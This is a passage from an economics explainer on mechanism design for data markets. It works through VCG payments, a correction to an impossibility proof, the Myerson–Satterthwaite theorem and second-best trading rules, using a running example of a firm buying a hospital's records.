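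The result can fail if the set of types has gaps. If the firm's value must be either 4 or 10 and the hospital's cost is 6, any price between 4 and 10, not only 6, leads to the efficient decision. The result can also fail where valuations have a kink. Suppose the firm has an ideal quantity of data and loses 1 for every unit by which the delivery misses it. The platform could then add a charge of 0.5 per unit requested without giving the firm a reason to lie, because requesting one unit less than its ideal would save the firm 0.5 but lose it 1. Holmström's own counterexample relies on a kink of this type.

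When there are only a few possible outcomes, the same result can be proved by a chain of comparisons, as *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* outlines. The paper calls two outcomes close if types arbitrarily near each other can lead to them, and shows that the payments for close outcomes must differ by a fixed amount. If the set of types is connected, a chain of close outcomes links any two outcomes, so the difference between their payments is also fixed.

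For the firm that values all the records at 10 and half of them at 8, the efficient amount falls from all to half when the hospital's cost of sharing everything reaches 4, and from half to nothing when it reaches 16. A hospital with a cost of 4 must be indifferent between sharing all and half. Sharing half saves it 2, so the payment for everything must be 2 higher than the payment for half. A hospital with a cost of 16 must be indifferent between sharing half and nothing, so the payment for half must be 8 higher than the payment for nothing. The payment for everything must therefore be 10 higher than the payment for nothing, even though the efficient amount never switches directly between the two.

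According to Yoon (2021), Carbajal later found a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness. Yoon notes that anyone looking for an efficient and truthful rule that is also voluntary and balanced can therefore limit the search to Groves payments. The remaining question is how large the fees can be.

### Why fees cannot cover the loss

If the firm and the hospital trade, the platform pays out $v - h_s(v)$ and takes in $c + h_b(c)$. In general its shortfall is

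$$r - p = (v - c)\,x(v,c) - h_b(c) - h_s(v).$$

The platform could break even on the running case if the two fees added up to 8. But the firm's fee, $h_b(c)$, does not depend on its report, so the firm owes it even when it gets no data. Suppose the firm finds the records worthless. The efficient decision is then not to trade, and the firm will refuse to take part if the fee is positive. Exempting it would make the fee depend on the report, and any firm whose gain was smaller than the fee could avoid paying by claiming that the records were worthless.

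Likewise, a hospital might have a cost so high that no trade with this firm is worthwhile, perhaps because its lawyers expect a lawsuit. It sells nothing and pays $h_s(v)$, so it will refuse to take part if that fee is positive. Both fees are therefore at most zero, and

$$r - p \;\ge\; (v - c)\,x(v,c).$$

For every pair of types, the shortfall is at least the gain from trade. In the running case, the firm pays at most 2 and the hospital receives at least 10, so the platform loses at least 8. VCG with zero fees has the smallest shortfall of any efficient and truthful rule under these conditions.

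The firm and the hospital each gain 8, although their trade creates only 8 in total. Each must receive the whole gain to want the platform to make the right decision, so the platform has to supply the second 8 from elsewhere. The same holds if the amount of data varies. If the firm values all the records at 10 and half of them at 8, and sharing costs the hospital 6 for all the records and 3 for half, the platform has the hospital share half, pays it 8, and charges the firm 3. The platform loses 5, which is again the whole gain from the trade.

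An outside body such as a government might think the trade worth subsidising, but these payments remove the incentive to lie only when the traders act separately. If the firm claims a value of 100, the hospital receives 100 and the firm still pays 2. The false claim costs the firm nothing, so the hospital could privately pay the firm to make it. The rule sets no limit on how much the two could take from the subsidy in this way.

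### Rival sellers and necessary partners

Competition between sellers reduces the deficit. If a second hospital holds equivalent records and has a cost of 6, the first hospital receives 6, as it did when the firm's value was known. The firm still pays 2, so the deficit falls from 8 to 4. Segal-Halevi and colleagues note that VCG also runs a deficit in larger double auctions, even though every trader may have rivals.

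How much a rival helps depends on how well its data can replace the first hospital's. The second hospital might hold records of a different population, worth only 7 to the firm, with a cost of 6. If the firm gains nothing from having both sets, trade with the second hospital alone would create a gain of 1. The first hospital therefore adds 7 to the total gain and receives 9, and the shortfall is 7.

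When sellers' datasets are useful only in combination, the subsidy is larger than the gain from trade. With the scans and the matching pathology results, the subsidy was already 5 when the firm's value was known. When that value is private, the firm must also keep the whole gain of 5, because it is as essential to the trade as the two hospitals. It then pays only the hospitals' costs, so the subsidy doubles to 10.

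| Sellers | Gain from trade | Firm pays | Sellers receive | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, cost 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| A rival with equivalent records, cost 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A rival with records worth only 7, cost 6 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Two hospitals whose data the firm needs together, costs 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

These are the lowest shortfalls that an efficient, truthful and voluntary rule can achieve for each set of sellers, provided the records might be worthless to the firm and each hospital's cost might be prohibitive. Hospitals with common kinds of records are the most likely to have close rivals, but a firm may care most about records that nobody else holds.

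### The theorem for data markets

Fan and colleagues state in Theorem 5.2 that no rule for a data market can have all four properties if buyers and sellers both have private types. The theorem is correct, but the proof in their appendix contains a mistake, and correcting it changes the explanation of why such a market fails.

The proof considers one buyer and one seller. Let $V_b$ be the value to the firm of the data that the platform chooses to trade, and let $V_s$ be minus the hospital's cost of supplying it. Groves payments make the firm pay $h_b - V_s$ and the hospital pay $h_s - V_b$, which is usually negative. Each party keeps $V_b + V_s$ minus its fee, so participation is voluntary if

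$$V_b + V_s \ge h_b \quad\text{and}\quad V_b + V_s \ge h_s.$$

The platform avoids a loss if $h_b + h_s \ge V_b + V_s$. So far the proof agrees with the argument above.

Fan and colleagues then let the firm's value $V_b$ go to zero while holding $V_s$ fixed, which gives $V_s \ge h_b$. They say that $V_b \ge h_s$ follows in the same way. Together with budget balance, these inequalities imply $h_b = V_s$ and $h_s = V_b$, so neither party pays or receives anything. A hospital that receives nothing will not bear a cost to share data, so they conclude that no trade happens.

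The error is keeping $V_s$ fixed. The hospital's cost depends on how much data the platform asks it to supply, and the platform asks for less as the firm's value falls. When the data is worthless to the firm, the efficient amount is zero, so $V_s$ is zero too. In the running case, $V_s$ is −2, so the faulty inequality requires a fee of −2 or less, and the firm pays nothing for the records. But with a fee of zero, VCG charges the firm 2, and no type of firm loses by taking part.

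The second inequality, $V_b \ge h_s$, is true in the running case but too weak. It allows a fee of up to 10 for the hospital, and a fee of 8 would cover the loss. The actual limit is lower because a hospital with a prohibitive cost would also have to pay the fee.

The repair, which does not appear in the paper's appendix, is to let the amount of data change with the reports. If the data is worthless to the firm, there is no trade, both $V_b$ and $V_s$ are zero, and participation requires $h_b \le 0$. If the hospital's cost is prohibitive, there is again no trade, and participation requires $h_s \le 0$. The two parties' payments to the platform then add up to

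$$(h_b - V_s) + (h_s - V_b) \;\le\; -(V_b + V_s),$$

so the platform loses at least the whole gain whenever trade is worthwhile. The four properties are still incompatible, as the theorem states. But the efficient trade does happen under Groves payments, and the property that fails is budget balance.

Both parties would accept the posted price of 5, which needs no subsidy, although a platform designer could conclude from the original proof that they would not trade at all without one. A posted price isn't efficient for all types, so it does not have to use Groves payments. Fan and colleagues' statement of Holmström's theorem can be read as saying that Groves mechanisms are the only truthful ones, but Holmström proves this only for rules that always choose the efficient outcome. They also claim that efficiency can be arbitrarily poor in any truthful, voluntary and subsidy-free market. That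 claim relies on the same inference from no subsidy to no trade, so it needs a separate proof.

In Fan and colleagues' simulated market for estimating an average, the hospital's cost rises with the square of the amount it shares. The first small amount costs almost nothing, so some trade may be worthwhile at any finite cost factor. The repaired argument still works because the amount shared and the gain from trade both shrink towards zero as the cost factor grows, so any positive fee would exceed the gain for some possible hospital.

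*Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy's revised version of the paper, appeared at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract repeats the results about seller payments and describes a condition under which both sides are satisfied and the market is efficient, but does not mention the impossibility theorem. This omission does not affect whether the theorem is true, because the corrected argument needs only Groves payments and the two extreme types.

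### A proof with four types

The argument so far assumes that the firm might find the data worthless and that the hospital's cost might be prohibitive. A platform may know enough to rule out both possibilities. For example, it might know that any firm that applies has a real use for medical records. Osogami, Wasserkrug and Shamash (2022), in *Mechanism Learning for Trading Networks*, prove an impossibility theorem that covers cases where both are ruled out. The paper studies networks of firms that trade through bilateral contracts, but the theorem concerns a single possible trade between two parties.

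The proof uses only the highest and lowest type on each side. Suppose the firm's value is either 4 or 10 and the hospital's cost is either 2 or 6. Trade is efficient unless the value is 4 and the cost is 6. Three steps give the payments when the value is 10 and the cost is 2.

1. If the hospital's cost is 2, the firm gets the records whether its value is 4 or 10, so truthfulness requires it to pay the same in both cases. A firm with a value of 4 will not pay more than 4, so a firm with a value of 10 pays at most 4 as well.
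2. If the firm's value is 10, the hospital sells whether its cost is 2 or 6, so it must receive the same in both cases. A hospital with a cost of 6 needs at least 6, so a hospital with a cost of 2 receives at least 6 as well.
3. The platform therefore loses at least 2.

This proof uses no probabilities and does not need the uniqueness of Groves payments. Osogami and colleagues point out that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, the best-known impossibility result for trade between two parties, assumes a continuous probability density over types and so does not cover finite sets of types. Their own theorem is weaker in another respect, because it rules out only dominant-strategy truthful rules, while Myerson and Satterthwaite also rule out Bayesian truthful ones.

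The theorem of Osogami and colleagues has two conditions. First, there must be some pair of types for which trade would create a loss. If trade is always worthwhile, as when the firm's value is at least 7 and the hospital's cost is at most 6, a fixed price between 6 and 7 meets every requirement. Second, for every type on one side there must be a type on the other side that makes trade worthwhile. This excludes a firm that finds the data worthless and a hospital whose cost exceeds any possible value. They reason that such parties should not be in the network. The Groves argument depends on those parties being possible, so the two proofs cover different markets.

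The same reasoning about fees connects the two cases. If the firm's value is at least $\underline v$, the firm can pay a fee of up to $\underline v - c$ when that is positive, so the most the platform can charge for the records is the larger of $c$ and $\underline v$. If the hospital's cost is at most $\bar c$, the least the platform can pay the hospital is the smaller of $v$ and $\bar c$. The table applies this to a firm with a value of 10 and a hospital with a cost of 2, under different assumptions about which values and costs the platform can rule out. The firm's value and the hospital's cost can lie anywhere within the ranges.

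| Firm's possible values | Hospital's possible costs | Firm pays at most | Hospital receives at least | Platform's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 | 2 | 10 | loses 8 |
| 0 to 12 | 0 to 6 | 2 | 6 | loses 4 |
| 4 to 12 | 0 to 6 | 4 | 6 | loses 2 |
| 7 to 12 | 0 to 6 | 7 | 6 | gains 1 |

If the platform knows that the hospital's cost is at most 6, the effect is the same as if a rival hospital had a cost of 6. The hospital cannot profit from claiming a cost above 6, because the platform would not believe the claim in the first case and would buy from the rival in the second.

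The last row makes the problem look easier to avoid than it is for data, because it assumes that the firm takes either all the records or none. Suppose instead that the quantity varies, as in the example where the firm values $q$ units at $\theta q - q^2/2$. Let $\theta$ lie between 7 and 12 and the hospital's cost per unit between 0 and 6. Some trade is always worthwhile, but the efficient quantity still depends on both $\theta$ and the cost. The efficient gain is half the square of their difference, or 32 when $\theta = 10$ and the cost is 2.

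The firm's fee can be at most 12.5, the gain of a firm with $\theta = 7$ facing the same hospital. The hospital's fee can be at most 8, the gain of a hospital with a cost of 6 facing the same firm. The fees therefore bring in at most 20.5, and the platform loses at least 11.5. The platform can thus run a deficit even when it is certain that the two sides should trade something, if they must also agree on how much.

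### Losses in one case and surpluses in another

Both proofs require the platform to avoid a loss on every pair of reports. In response to their own theorem, Osogami and colleagues require only budget balance on average and interim participation. Both conditions depend on a prior, which their first theorem did not need. They use only Groves payments and search for fees by linear programming, or by machine learning when there are too many types for linear programming. In experiments on randomly generated trades where the four properties cannot all hold on every pair of reports, they found rules that satisfy the relaxed conditions.

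With a finite list of types, however, other payments are possible and sometimes better than Groves payments. In the example with values of 4 and 10 and costs of 2 and 6, suppose all four pairs are equally likely. The average gain from trade is then 3.5. Under Groves payments each party keeps the whole gain before fees, so the fees must bring in 3.5 on average. A firm with a value of 4 expects a gain of 1, so its fee can average at most 1. A hospital with a cost of 6 expects a gain of 2, so its fee can average at most 2. Together the fees bring in at most 3 on average, which leaves the platform 0.5 short.

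Different prices solve the problem. The platform charges the firm 4 if the hospital's cost is 2, and 10 if it is 6. It pays the hospital 2 if the firm's value is 4, and 6 if it is 10. Honesty remains a dominant strategy, every worthwhile trade happens, and nobody loses by taking part.

| Firm's value | Hospital's cost | Firm pays | Hospital receives | Platform's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
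| 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are not Groves payments, because when the hospital's cost is 6, the firm pays 4 more than that cost if it buys and nothing if it doesn't. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) studies payments like these, with charges that depend on the chosen outcome, and shows that they can raise more money than ordinary Groves payments when the set of types has gaps. The platform in the example still loses 2 when the firm's value is 10 and the hospital's cost is 2, as the four-type proof requires, but it gains 1 on average.

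## The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The rule with four prices works because the firm's value must be 4 or 10 and the hospital's cost 2 or 6. When valuations can lie anywhere in an interval, only Groves payments make trade efficient and honesty best whatever the other side reports, and the platform loses money on them. Bayesian truthfulness allows more payment rules. The firm reports its value without seeing the hospital's cost, so its payment has to make honesty best only on average over the possible costs. The platform can raise the payment in some cases and lower it in others, which might let it make the firm's payment equal the hospital's receipt.

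### A rule that always balances

According to *Efficient Mechanism Design* (Krishna and Perry, 1998), Kenneth Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a rule of this kind in 1979. The rule charges or pays each party for the average effect of its report on the others.

Suppose that the firm's value and the hospital's cost are each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 12, independently of each other. A firm that reports $v$ gets the records whenever the hospital's cost is below $v$, so on average its report imposes a cost of $v^2/24$ on the hospital. A hospital that reports $c$ gives the firm an average value of $6 - c^2/24$. The firm pays the hospital both amounts, less a constant of 3 that divides the gains evenly:

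$$t(v,c) = \frac{v^2}{24} + \left(6 - \frac{c^2}{24}\right) - 3.$$

A firm with value $v$ that reports $m$ gets the records with probability $m/12$. Its report affects its expected surplus only through $vm/12 - m^2/24$, which is largest at $m = v$, so the firm reports truthfully. A similar calculation shows that the hospital does too. Every worthwhile trade therefore happens, and the platform never handles any money. In the running example, the firm pays 7.

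But the firm owes the payment even when it gets nothing. A firm with a value of 4 that meets a hospital with a cost of 6 pays about 2.2 and receives no records. On average a firm with value $v$ gains $v^2/24 - 1$, so firms with values below about 4.9 will stay away. Hospitals with costs above about 7.1 will stay away too. A different constant only moves the loss from one side to the other, because the expected surpluses of the firm with value 0 and the hospital with cost 12 always add up to −2. The rule would work if both parties signed up before they knew their valuations, when each expects to gain 1.

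William Vickrey showed in 1961 that dominant-strategy truthfulness and efficiency conflict with freedom from subsidy. The 1979 rule removed this conflict but did not guarantee voluntary participation. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no rule can satisfy all the requirements, even when honesty only has to be the best strategy on average.

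### The theorem and its premises

The theorem assumes the following.

- One seller and one buyer may trade a single indivisible good.
- Each party knows its own valuation. The two valuations are statistically independent, and both parties know the distributions.
- The seller's cost has a continuous, positive density on an interval from $\underline c$ to $\bar c$, and the buyer's value has one on an interval from $\underline v$ to $\bar v$. The interiors of the two intervals overlap.
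- Both parties are risk-neutral, and their payoffs are linear in money.
- Participation is voluntary interim, so no party that knows its own type expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the trade subsidises it.

Under these premises, no Bayesian truthful rule makes the trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. By the revelation principle, no equilibrium of any auction, negotiation or platform does so either. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that haggling over time does not help if both sides discount the future at the same rate, because a delayed deal is then equivalent to a lower probability of an immediate one.

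The overlap condition excludes markets in which trade is always worthwhile, where a fixed price is efficient. The positive-density condition excludes markets with only a few possible types, such as the values and costs behind the four prices, where the theorem can also fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that spreading even a small density over all of the overlapping intervals is enough to make the impossibility result hold again.

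### Truthfulness fixes the rents

The proof begins by working out how much surplus honesty costs. Let $X_b(v)$ be the probability that a firm with value $v$ gets the records, averaged over the hospital's costs, and let $X_s(c)$ be the probability that a hospital with cost $c$ sells. As before, $P(v)$ and $R(c)$ are the average payments. The expected surpluses are

$$U_b(v) = v\,X_b(v) - P(v), \qquad U_s(c) = R(c) - c\,X_s(c).$$

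The argument that determined Myerson's payments to a seller applies to these averages as well. A firm with value $v$ that reports a slightly lower value $v'$ gets the same average outcome as an honest firm with value $v'$, but values the records by $v - v'$ more. Honesty therefore requires that $X_b$ never falls as the value rises, and that the slope of $U_b$ at $v$ is $X_b(v)$. If a firm with a value of about 7 has a 60% chance of getting the records, then a firm whose value is 0.1 higher must expect about 0.06 more surplus. Adding up the slopes gives

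$$U_b(v) = U_b(\underline v) + \int_{\underline v}^{v} X_b(t)\,dt, \qquad U_s(c) = U_s(\bar c) + \int_{c}^{\bar c} X_s(t)\,dt.$$

Once the platform has fixed which pairs of types trade, changing the payments can only shift the surplus of all firms by one common amount and that of all hospitals by another. The firm with the lowest value and the hospital with the highest cost gain the least, so if those two are willing to participate, everyone is.

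### Virtual values and virtual costs

Let $F$ and $f$ be the distribution function and density of the hospital's cost, and $G$ and $g$ those of the firm's value. A higher chance of trade for firms with value $t$ raises the surplus of every firm with a value above $t$, which is a share $1 - G(t)$ of all firms. The firm's expected surplus is therefore $U_b(\underline v)$ plus the integral of $(1 - G(t))X_b(t)$, and the hospital's is $U_s(\bar c)$ plus the integral of $F(t)X_s(t)$.

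The gains from trade have to cover both surpluses and whatever the platform keeps. If $\Pi$ is the platform's expected profit, which is negative if it runs a deficit, this accounting gives

$$\Pi + U_b(\underline v) + U_s(\bar c) = E\big[(\varphi(v) - \psi(c))\,x(v,c)\big],$$

where

$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - G(v)}{g(v)}, \qquad \psi(c) = c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}.$$

A buyer with a known value uses the virtual cost $\psi(c)$ to choose its offer. The counterpart for the firm is its *virtual value* $\varphi(v)$, which is $v$ minus the extra rent that firms with higher values must keep if the platform also trades with a firm of value $v$.

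With both valuations spread evenly from 0 to 12, $\varphi(v) = 2v - 12$ and $\psi(c) = 2c$. In the running case the virtual value is 8 and the virtual cost is 4, so the trade adds 4 to the sum on the right. A firm with a value of 8 and a hospital with a cost of 6 would together gain 2 by trading, but their virtual value is 4 and their virtual cost is 12. Letting them trade subtracts 8 from the sum, because the platform must then leave more surplus to firms with higher values and hospitals with lower costs.

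If participation is voluntary and the platform doesn't lose money on average, every term on the left of the accounting equation is at least zero. A trading rule is therefore feasible only if its expected virtual value minus virtual cost is nonnegative.

The condition is also sufficient, provided that $X_b$ never falls with the value and $X_s$ never rises with the cost. The platform sets payments by the two integral formulas, with zero surplus for the lowest-value firm and the highest-cost hospital. Its expected profit then equals the right-hand side. It can pass this profit to the hospital through a single direct payment from the firm, as in the earlier construction that turns balance on average into exact balance. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the test for any independent priors, including priors without densities, in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*.

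### Why the efficient rule fails the test

Under the efficient rule, the firm gets the records whenever the firm's value exceeds the hospital's cost, so $X_b(t) = F(t)$. Similarly, $X_s(t) = 1 - G(t)$. The firm's average rent is therefore the integral of $F(t)(1 - G(t))$ over its possible values, and the hospital's is the integral of the same expression over its possible costs.

The expression $F(t)(1 - G(t))$ is also the probability that a price $t$ lies between the hospital's cost and the firm's value. The gain from a trade, $v - c$, is the length of the interval of such prices. The average gain is therefore the integral of this probability over all prices.

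The firm's rent includes the part of this integral above $\underline v$, and the hospital's rent includes the part below $\bar c$. When the two ranges of valuations overlap, the rents together cover the whole gain and count the prices between $\underline v$ and $\bar c$ twice. The platform is short by the part it pays twice:

$$D = \int_{\underline v}^{\bar c} F(t)\,(1 - G(t))\,dt.$$

The integral is positive whenever the interiors of the intervals overlap, which proves the theorem. It is also the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this minimum is the same whether the outside party pays a lump sum or varies the subsidy with the reports.

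If both valuations can lie anywhere from 0 to 12, every price in that range is counted twice, once for the buyer and once for the seller, so the subsidy equals the average gain from trade, which is 2. The VCG rule with zero fees also loses 2 on average, so the platform saves nothing by requiring only Bayesian truthfulness instead of dominant-strategy truthfulness.

### The uniform case and the second best

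The arithmetic is simplest if both valuations are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which amounts to counting the hospital's and the firm's money in units of $12 million. Half of all pairs should then trade, and the average gain over all pairs is 1/6. The virtual value is $2v - 1$ and the virtual cost is $2c$, so a trading rule is feasible only if

$$E\big[(2(v - c) - 1)\,x(v,c)\big] \ge 0.$$

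In other words, the value must exceed the cost by at least 1/2 on average over the trades that happen. Under the efficient rule, the average gap is only 1/3, so the left-hand side is −1/6 and the required subsidy is 1/6.

To raise the average gap without a subsidy, the platform has to give up the trades with the smallest gains. The rule that maximises expected gains subject to the test is the *second best*. Myerson and Satterthwaite find it with a Lagrangian, which adds the test to the expected gains with a weight $\lambda$. The solution is to trade whenever

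$$v - \alpha\,\frac{1 - G(v)}{g(v)} \;\ge\; c + \alpha\,\frac{F(c)}{f(c)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the efficient rule, and with $\alpha = 1$ the parties trade only if the virtual value is at least the virtual cost. The second best uses the $\alpha$ at which the test holds with equality. The method works directly if the virtual value rises with $v$ and the virtual cost rises with $c$, as they do for many common distributions.

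In the uniform case the condition reduces to $v - c \ge k$ for some threshold $k$. The density of a positive gap between value and cost falls linearly to zero at 1, so the average gap among pairs above the threshold is a third of the way from $k$ to 1, or $(1 + 2k)/3$. This average must be 1/2, so $k = 1/4$.

The probability of trade is then $\tfrac12 \cdot (3/4)^2 = 9/32$, and the expected gain is half of that, 9/64. This is 27/32 of the first-best gain of 1/6, or about 84%. The platform turns away 7 in every 16 worthwhile trades, but these have the smallest gains, so it loses about 16% of the total. The loss can be larger under other priors, but Liu and colleagues prove that the second best always achieves at least half of the first-best gains.

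For the hospital and the firm, the second-best rule allows a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 3. The average gain is about 1.69, compared with 2 under the efficient rule. To achieve the efficient outcome, a public body would have to pay an average subsidy of 2 per pair, which would raise the average gain by only about 0.31. Most of the subsidy would go to hospitals and firms that would have traded without it.

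The platform could also run the second-best rule with dominant-strategy truthful payments. If the firm's value $v$ exceeds the hospital's cost $c$ by at least 3, the platform charges the firm $c + 3$ and pays the hospital $v - 3$. Each price depends only on the other party's report, and neither party loses by taking part. In the running case, the firm pays 5, the hospital receives 7 and the platform loses 2. If the value is 8 and the cost is 4, the platform gains 2. The platform breaks even on average because the average gap between value and cost among trading pairs is 6.

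This is an instance of a more general result. Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2012), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, prove that with linear utilities and independent one-dimensional types, every Bayesian truthful rule has a dominant-strategy truthful equivalent that gives each type the same expected surplus and produces the same expected total surplus. The advantage of Bayesian truthfulness for the hospital and the firm is that it allows the budget to balance every time, while this dominant-strategy version balances it only on average.

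A profit-seeking platform will allow fewer trades than the second best. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who controls the only trading channel maximizes profit by setting $\alpha = 1$. In the running case, the broker would allow a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 6, charging the firm $c + 6 = 8$ and paying the hospital $v - 6 = 4$. The average gains from trade fall to 1, half of the first best, and the broker keeps half of them.

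### Splitting the difference

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, analyses the double auction, in which the parties trade at the midpoint of their offers. Both sides shade their offers, the buyer bidding low and the seller asking high, so the auction loses some worthwhile trades. But in the uniform case, the linear equilibrium described earlier for the hospital and the firm produces the second-best gains, which are the most that any voluntary and unsubsidised rule can achieve.

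Suppose, on the scale from 0 to 1, that the firm bids $\tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}$. Its bids are then spread evenly from 1/12 to 3/4. A hospital with cost $c$ that asks $a$ sells with probability $\tfrac32(\tfrac34 - a)$. When it sells, the firm's bid is on average halfway between $a$ and 3/4, and the price is halfway between that bid and $a$. The hospital's expected profit is

$$\tfrac32\left(\tfrac34 - a\right)\left(\tfrac34 a + \tfrac3{16} - c\right).$$

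A higher ask raises the second bracket and lowers the first. For any cost low enough to allow a sale, the profit is largest at $a = \tfrac23 c + \tfrac14$. A corresponding calculation shows that the firm's bid is the best response to this ask, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

The bid reaches the ask exactly when $v - c \ge \tfrac14$, which is the second-best condition. The firm with value 0 and the hospital with cost 1 never trade or pay, so both have zero surplus. No money enters or leaves the exchange. Myerson and Satterthwaite conclude that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game produces higher expected gains for these priors.

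The result depends on the uniform priors. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, study a wider class of auctions in which the price can lie anywhere between the bid and the ask. They find that for generic beliefs, the equilibria of these auctions are inefficient even by the second-best standard.

The auction's efficiency also depends on which equilibrium the parties play. If the hospital asks 1/2 whenever its cost is below 1/2, and the firm bids 1/2 whenever its value is above 1/2, neither can gain by changing its offer. The auction then works like a posted price of 1/2 and captures three quarters of the first-best gains. Leininger, Linhart and Radner, in *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found many equilibria with such stepped strategies and concluded that equilibrium theory gives no basis for recommending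 the auction in practice.

Across the eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their offers were qualitatively consistent with the linear strategies.

The parties must also be willing to walk away from a gain they know about. A firm that values the data at $8 bids about $6.30, and a hospital with a cost of $6 asks for $7. The bid is below the ask, so they don't trade. But if each knows the other's strategy and sees its offer, it can work out that a trade would create a gain of $2. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that the parties forgo a gain in this way with probability 7/32. If they expect to reopen talks afterwards, they have less reason to make the same offers in the first place, so the platform must be able to prevent renegotiation.

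### A break-even test for any market

The same reasoning about rents applies to markets with more traders and to goods that come in different quantities. Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, shows that every efficient and Bayesian truthful rule gives each party, once it knows its type, the same expected surplus as some Groves mechanism. Checking Groves mechanisms is therefore enough to determine whether efficient trade is possible.

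Let $T$ be the total gain from efficient trade among $n$ parties. Under Groves payments without fees, each party ends up with the whole of $T$, although the trade creates $T$ only once. The platform therefore has to find $(n-1)T$. It can recover some of this through a constant fee for each party, but party $i$ will refuse to pay more than $m_i$, the expected value of $T$ when party $i$ has its worst-off type. Efficient trade is possible exactly when

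$$(n-1)\,E[T] \;\le\; \sum_i m_i.$$

Equivalently, VCG must at least break even in expectation when its fees leave each party's worst-off type with zero surplus. *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms* (Makowski and Mezzetti, 1994) established the condition in terms of charges that do not distort incentives. These charges must cover the deficit from giving every party the total gain.

Krishna and Perry prove that no efficient, Bayesian truthful and voluntary rule can collect more than these VCG payments. If the payments leave a deficit, so does every other such rule. If they produce a surplus, the platform can use the 1979 rule, which always balances the budget, and shift constant amounts between the parties so that none of them expects to lose. The proof allows a type to consist of several numbers, so a hospital could have separate private costs for sharing scans, notes and test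 results. It requires that types be independent and that each party's set of possible types have no gaps.

The table shows the results of the test for the hospital and the firm and for the other markets considered so far. All valuations are independent and uniformly distributed over the ranges shown.

| Market | Average gain | Platform must find | Fees can raise | Platform's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
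| Firm's value known to be 10, hospital's cost 0 to 12 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.17 | breaks even |
| Firm's value 0 to 12, hospital's cost 0 to 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 | loses 2 |
| Firm's value 4 to 12, hospital's cost 0 to 6 | 5.03 | 5.03 | 3.58 | loses 1.44 |
| Firm's value 7 to 12, hospital's cost 0 to 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | gains 1 |
| Firm's value 0 to 12, two hospitals with equivalent records, costs 0 to 12 | 3 | 6 | 4 | loses 2 |
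| Firm's value known to be 10, two hospitals whose data it needs together, costs 0 to 10 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | loses 1.67 |

The test also explains why a posted price suffices when only the hospital has private information. If the firm's value is known, the platform can charge it a fee equal to the entire expected gain, which exactly covers the deficit. Once the firm's value is private as well, the largest fee that every possible firm would accept is the expected gain of the least interested one.

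Better information about the traders reduces the deficit but does not easily remove it. With values from 4 to 12 and costs from 0 to 6, trade is worthwhile for 23 pairs in 24, yet the platform still loses 1.44 on average if it makes every worthwhile trade. Without a subsidy, the second-best mechanism makes a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by about 2.3. It gives up about 16% of the worthwhile trades but only 4% of the gains, because the lost trades are again those with small gains.

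Adding a rival hospital raises the average gain from 2 to 3 but leaves the subsidy at 2. The platform needs more money before fees because it must now give three parties an incentive to report truthfully. But a hospital with a prohibitive cost can no longer stop the firm from buying, since the firm can buy from the other one. Each hospital's fee can therefore be as high as 2, the average gain that the other hospital would create alone.

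When the firm can buy any quantity of data, requiring honesty to be optimal only on average does not remove the deficit either. In the earlier example, with $\theta$ between 7 and 12 and the hospital's cost per unit between 0 and 6, the efficient gain averages 23.7. The worst-off firm expects to gain 9.5 and the worst-off hospital about 7.2, so the platform can collect at most 16.7 in fees and loses at least 7 on average, about 30% of the gains.

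## Assumptions that can be dropped, and what that buys

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that efficient trade needs a subsidy under certain assumptions, but economists have found ways to avoid the subsidy by relaxing almost any one of them. Some of these exceptions suit the sale of data better than others, because they require only information that a platform could plausibly gather, rather than bets that a hospital board would not approve.

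### Screening the traders

A fixed price is efficient when buyers' values and sellers' costs do not overlap, and a platform can reduce the overlap by screening its members. With values from 4 to 12 and costs from 0 to 6, efficient trade needs an average subsidy of 1.44. If the platform admits only hospitals that have already cleaned and de-identified their records, the highest cost might drop to 5, and the subsidy would fall to 0.84. If the highest cost were 4, a fixed price of 4 would produce every worthwhile trade.

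Businesses that collect data anyway and can share it at almost no cost come close to this condition. Screening out low-value buyers is harder to justify, because copies cost so little that even a firm with a value of 1 may be worth serving. A platform can balance its budget by turning such firms away to keep buyers' values and sellers' costs from overlapping, but it loses their trades.

### A short list of possible valuations

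The theorem also assumes that valuations can lie anywhere in an interval. Suppose instead that the firm's value is either 4 or 10, the hospital's cost is either 0 or 6, and all four pairs are equally likely. Three prices are then enough to get all the properties that cannot hold together under the theorem's assumptions.

| Firm's value | Hospital's cost | Price | Firm's gain | Hospital's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
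| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | no trade | 0 | 0 |

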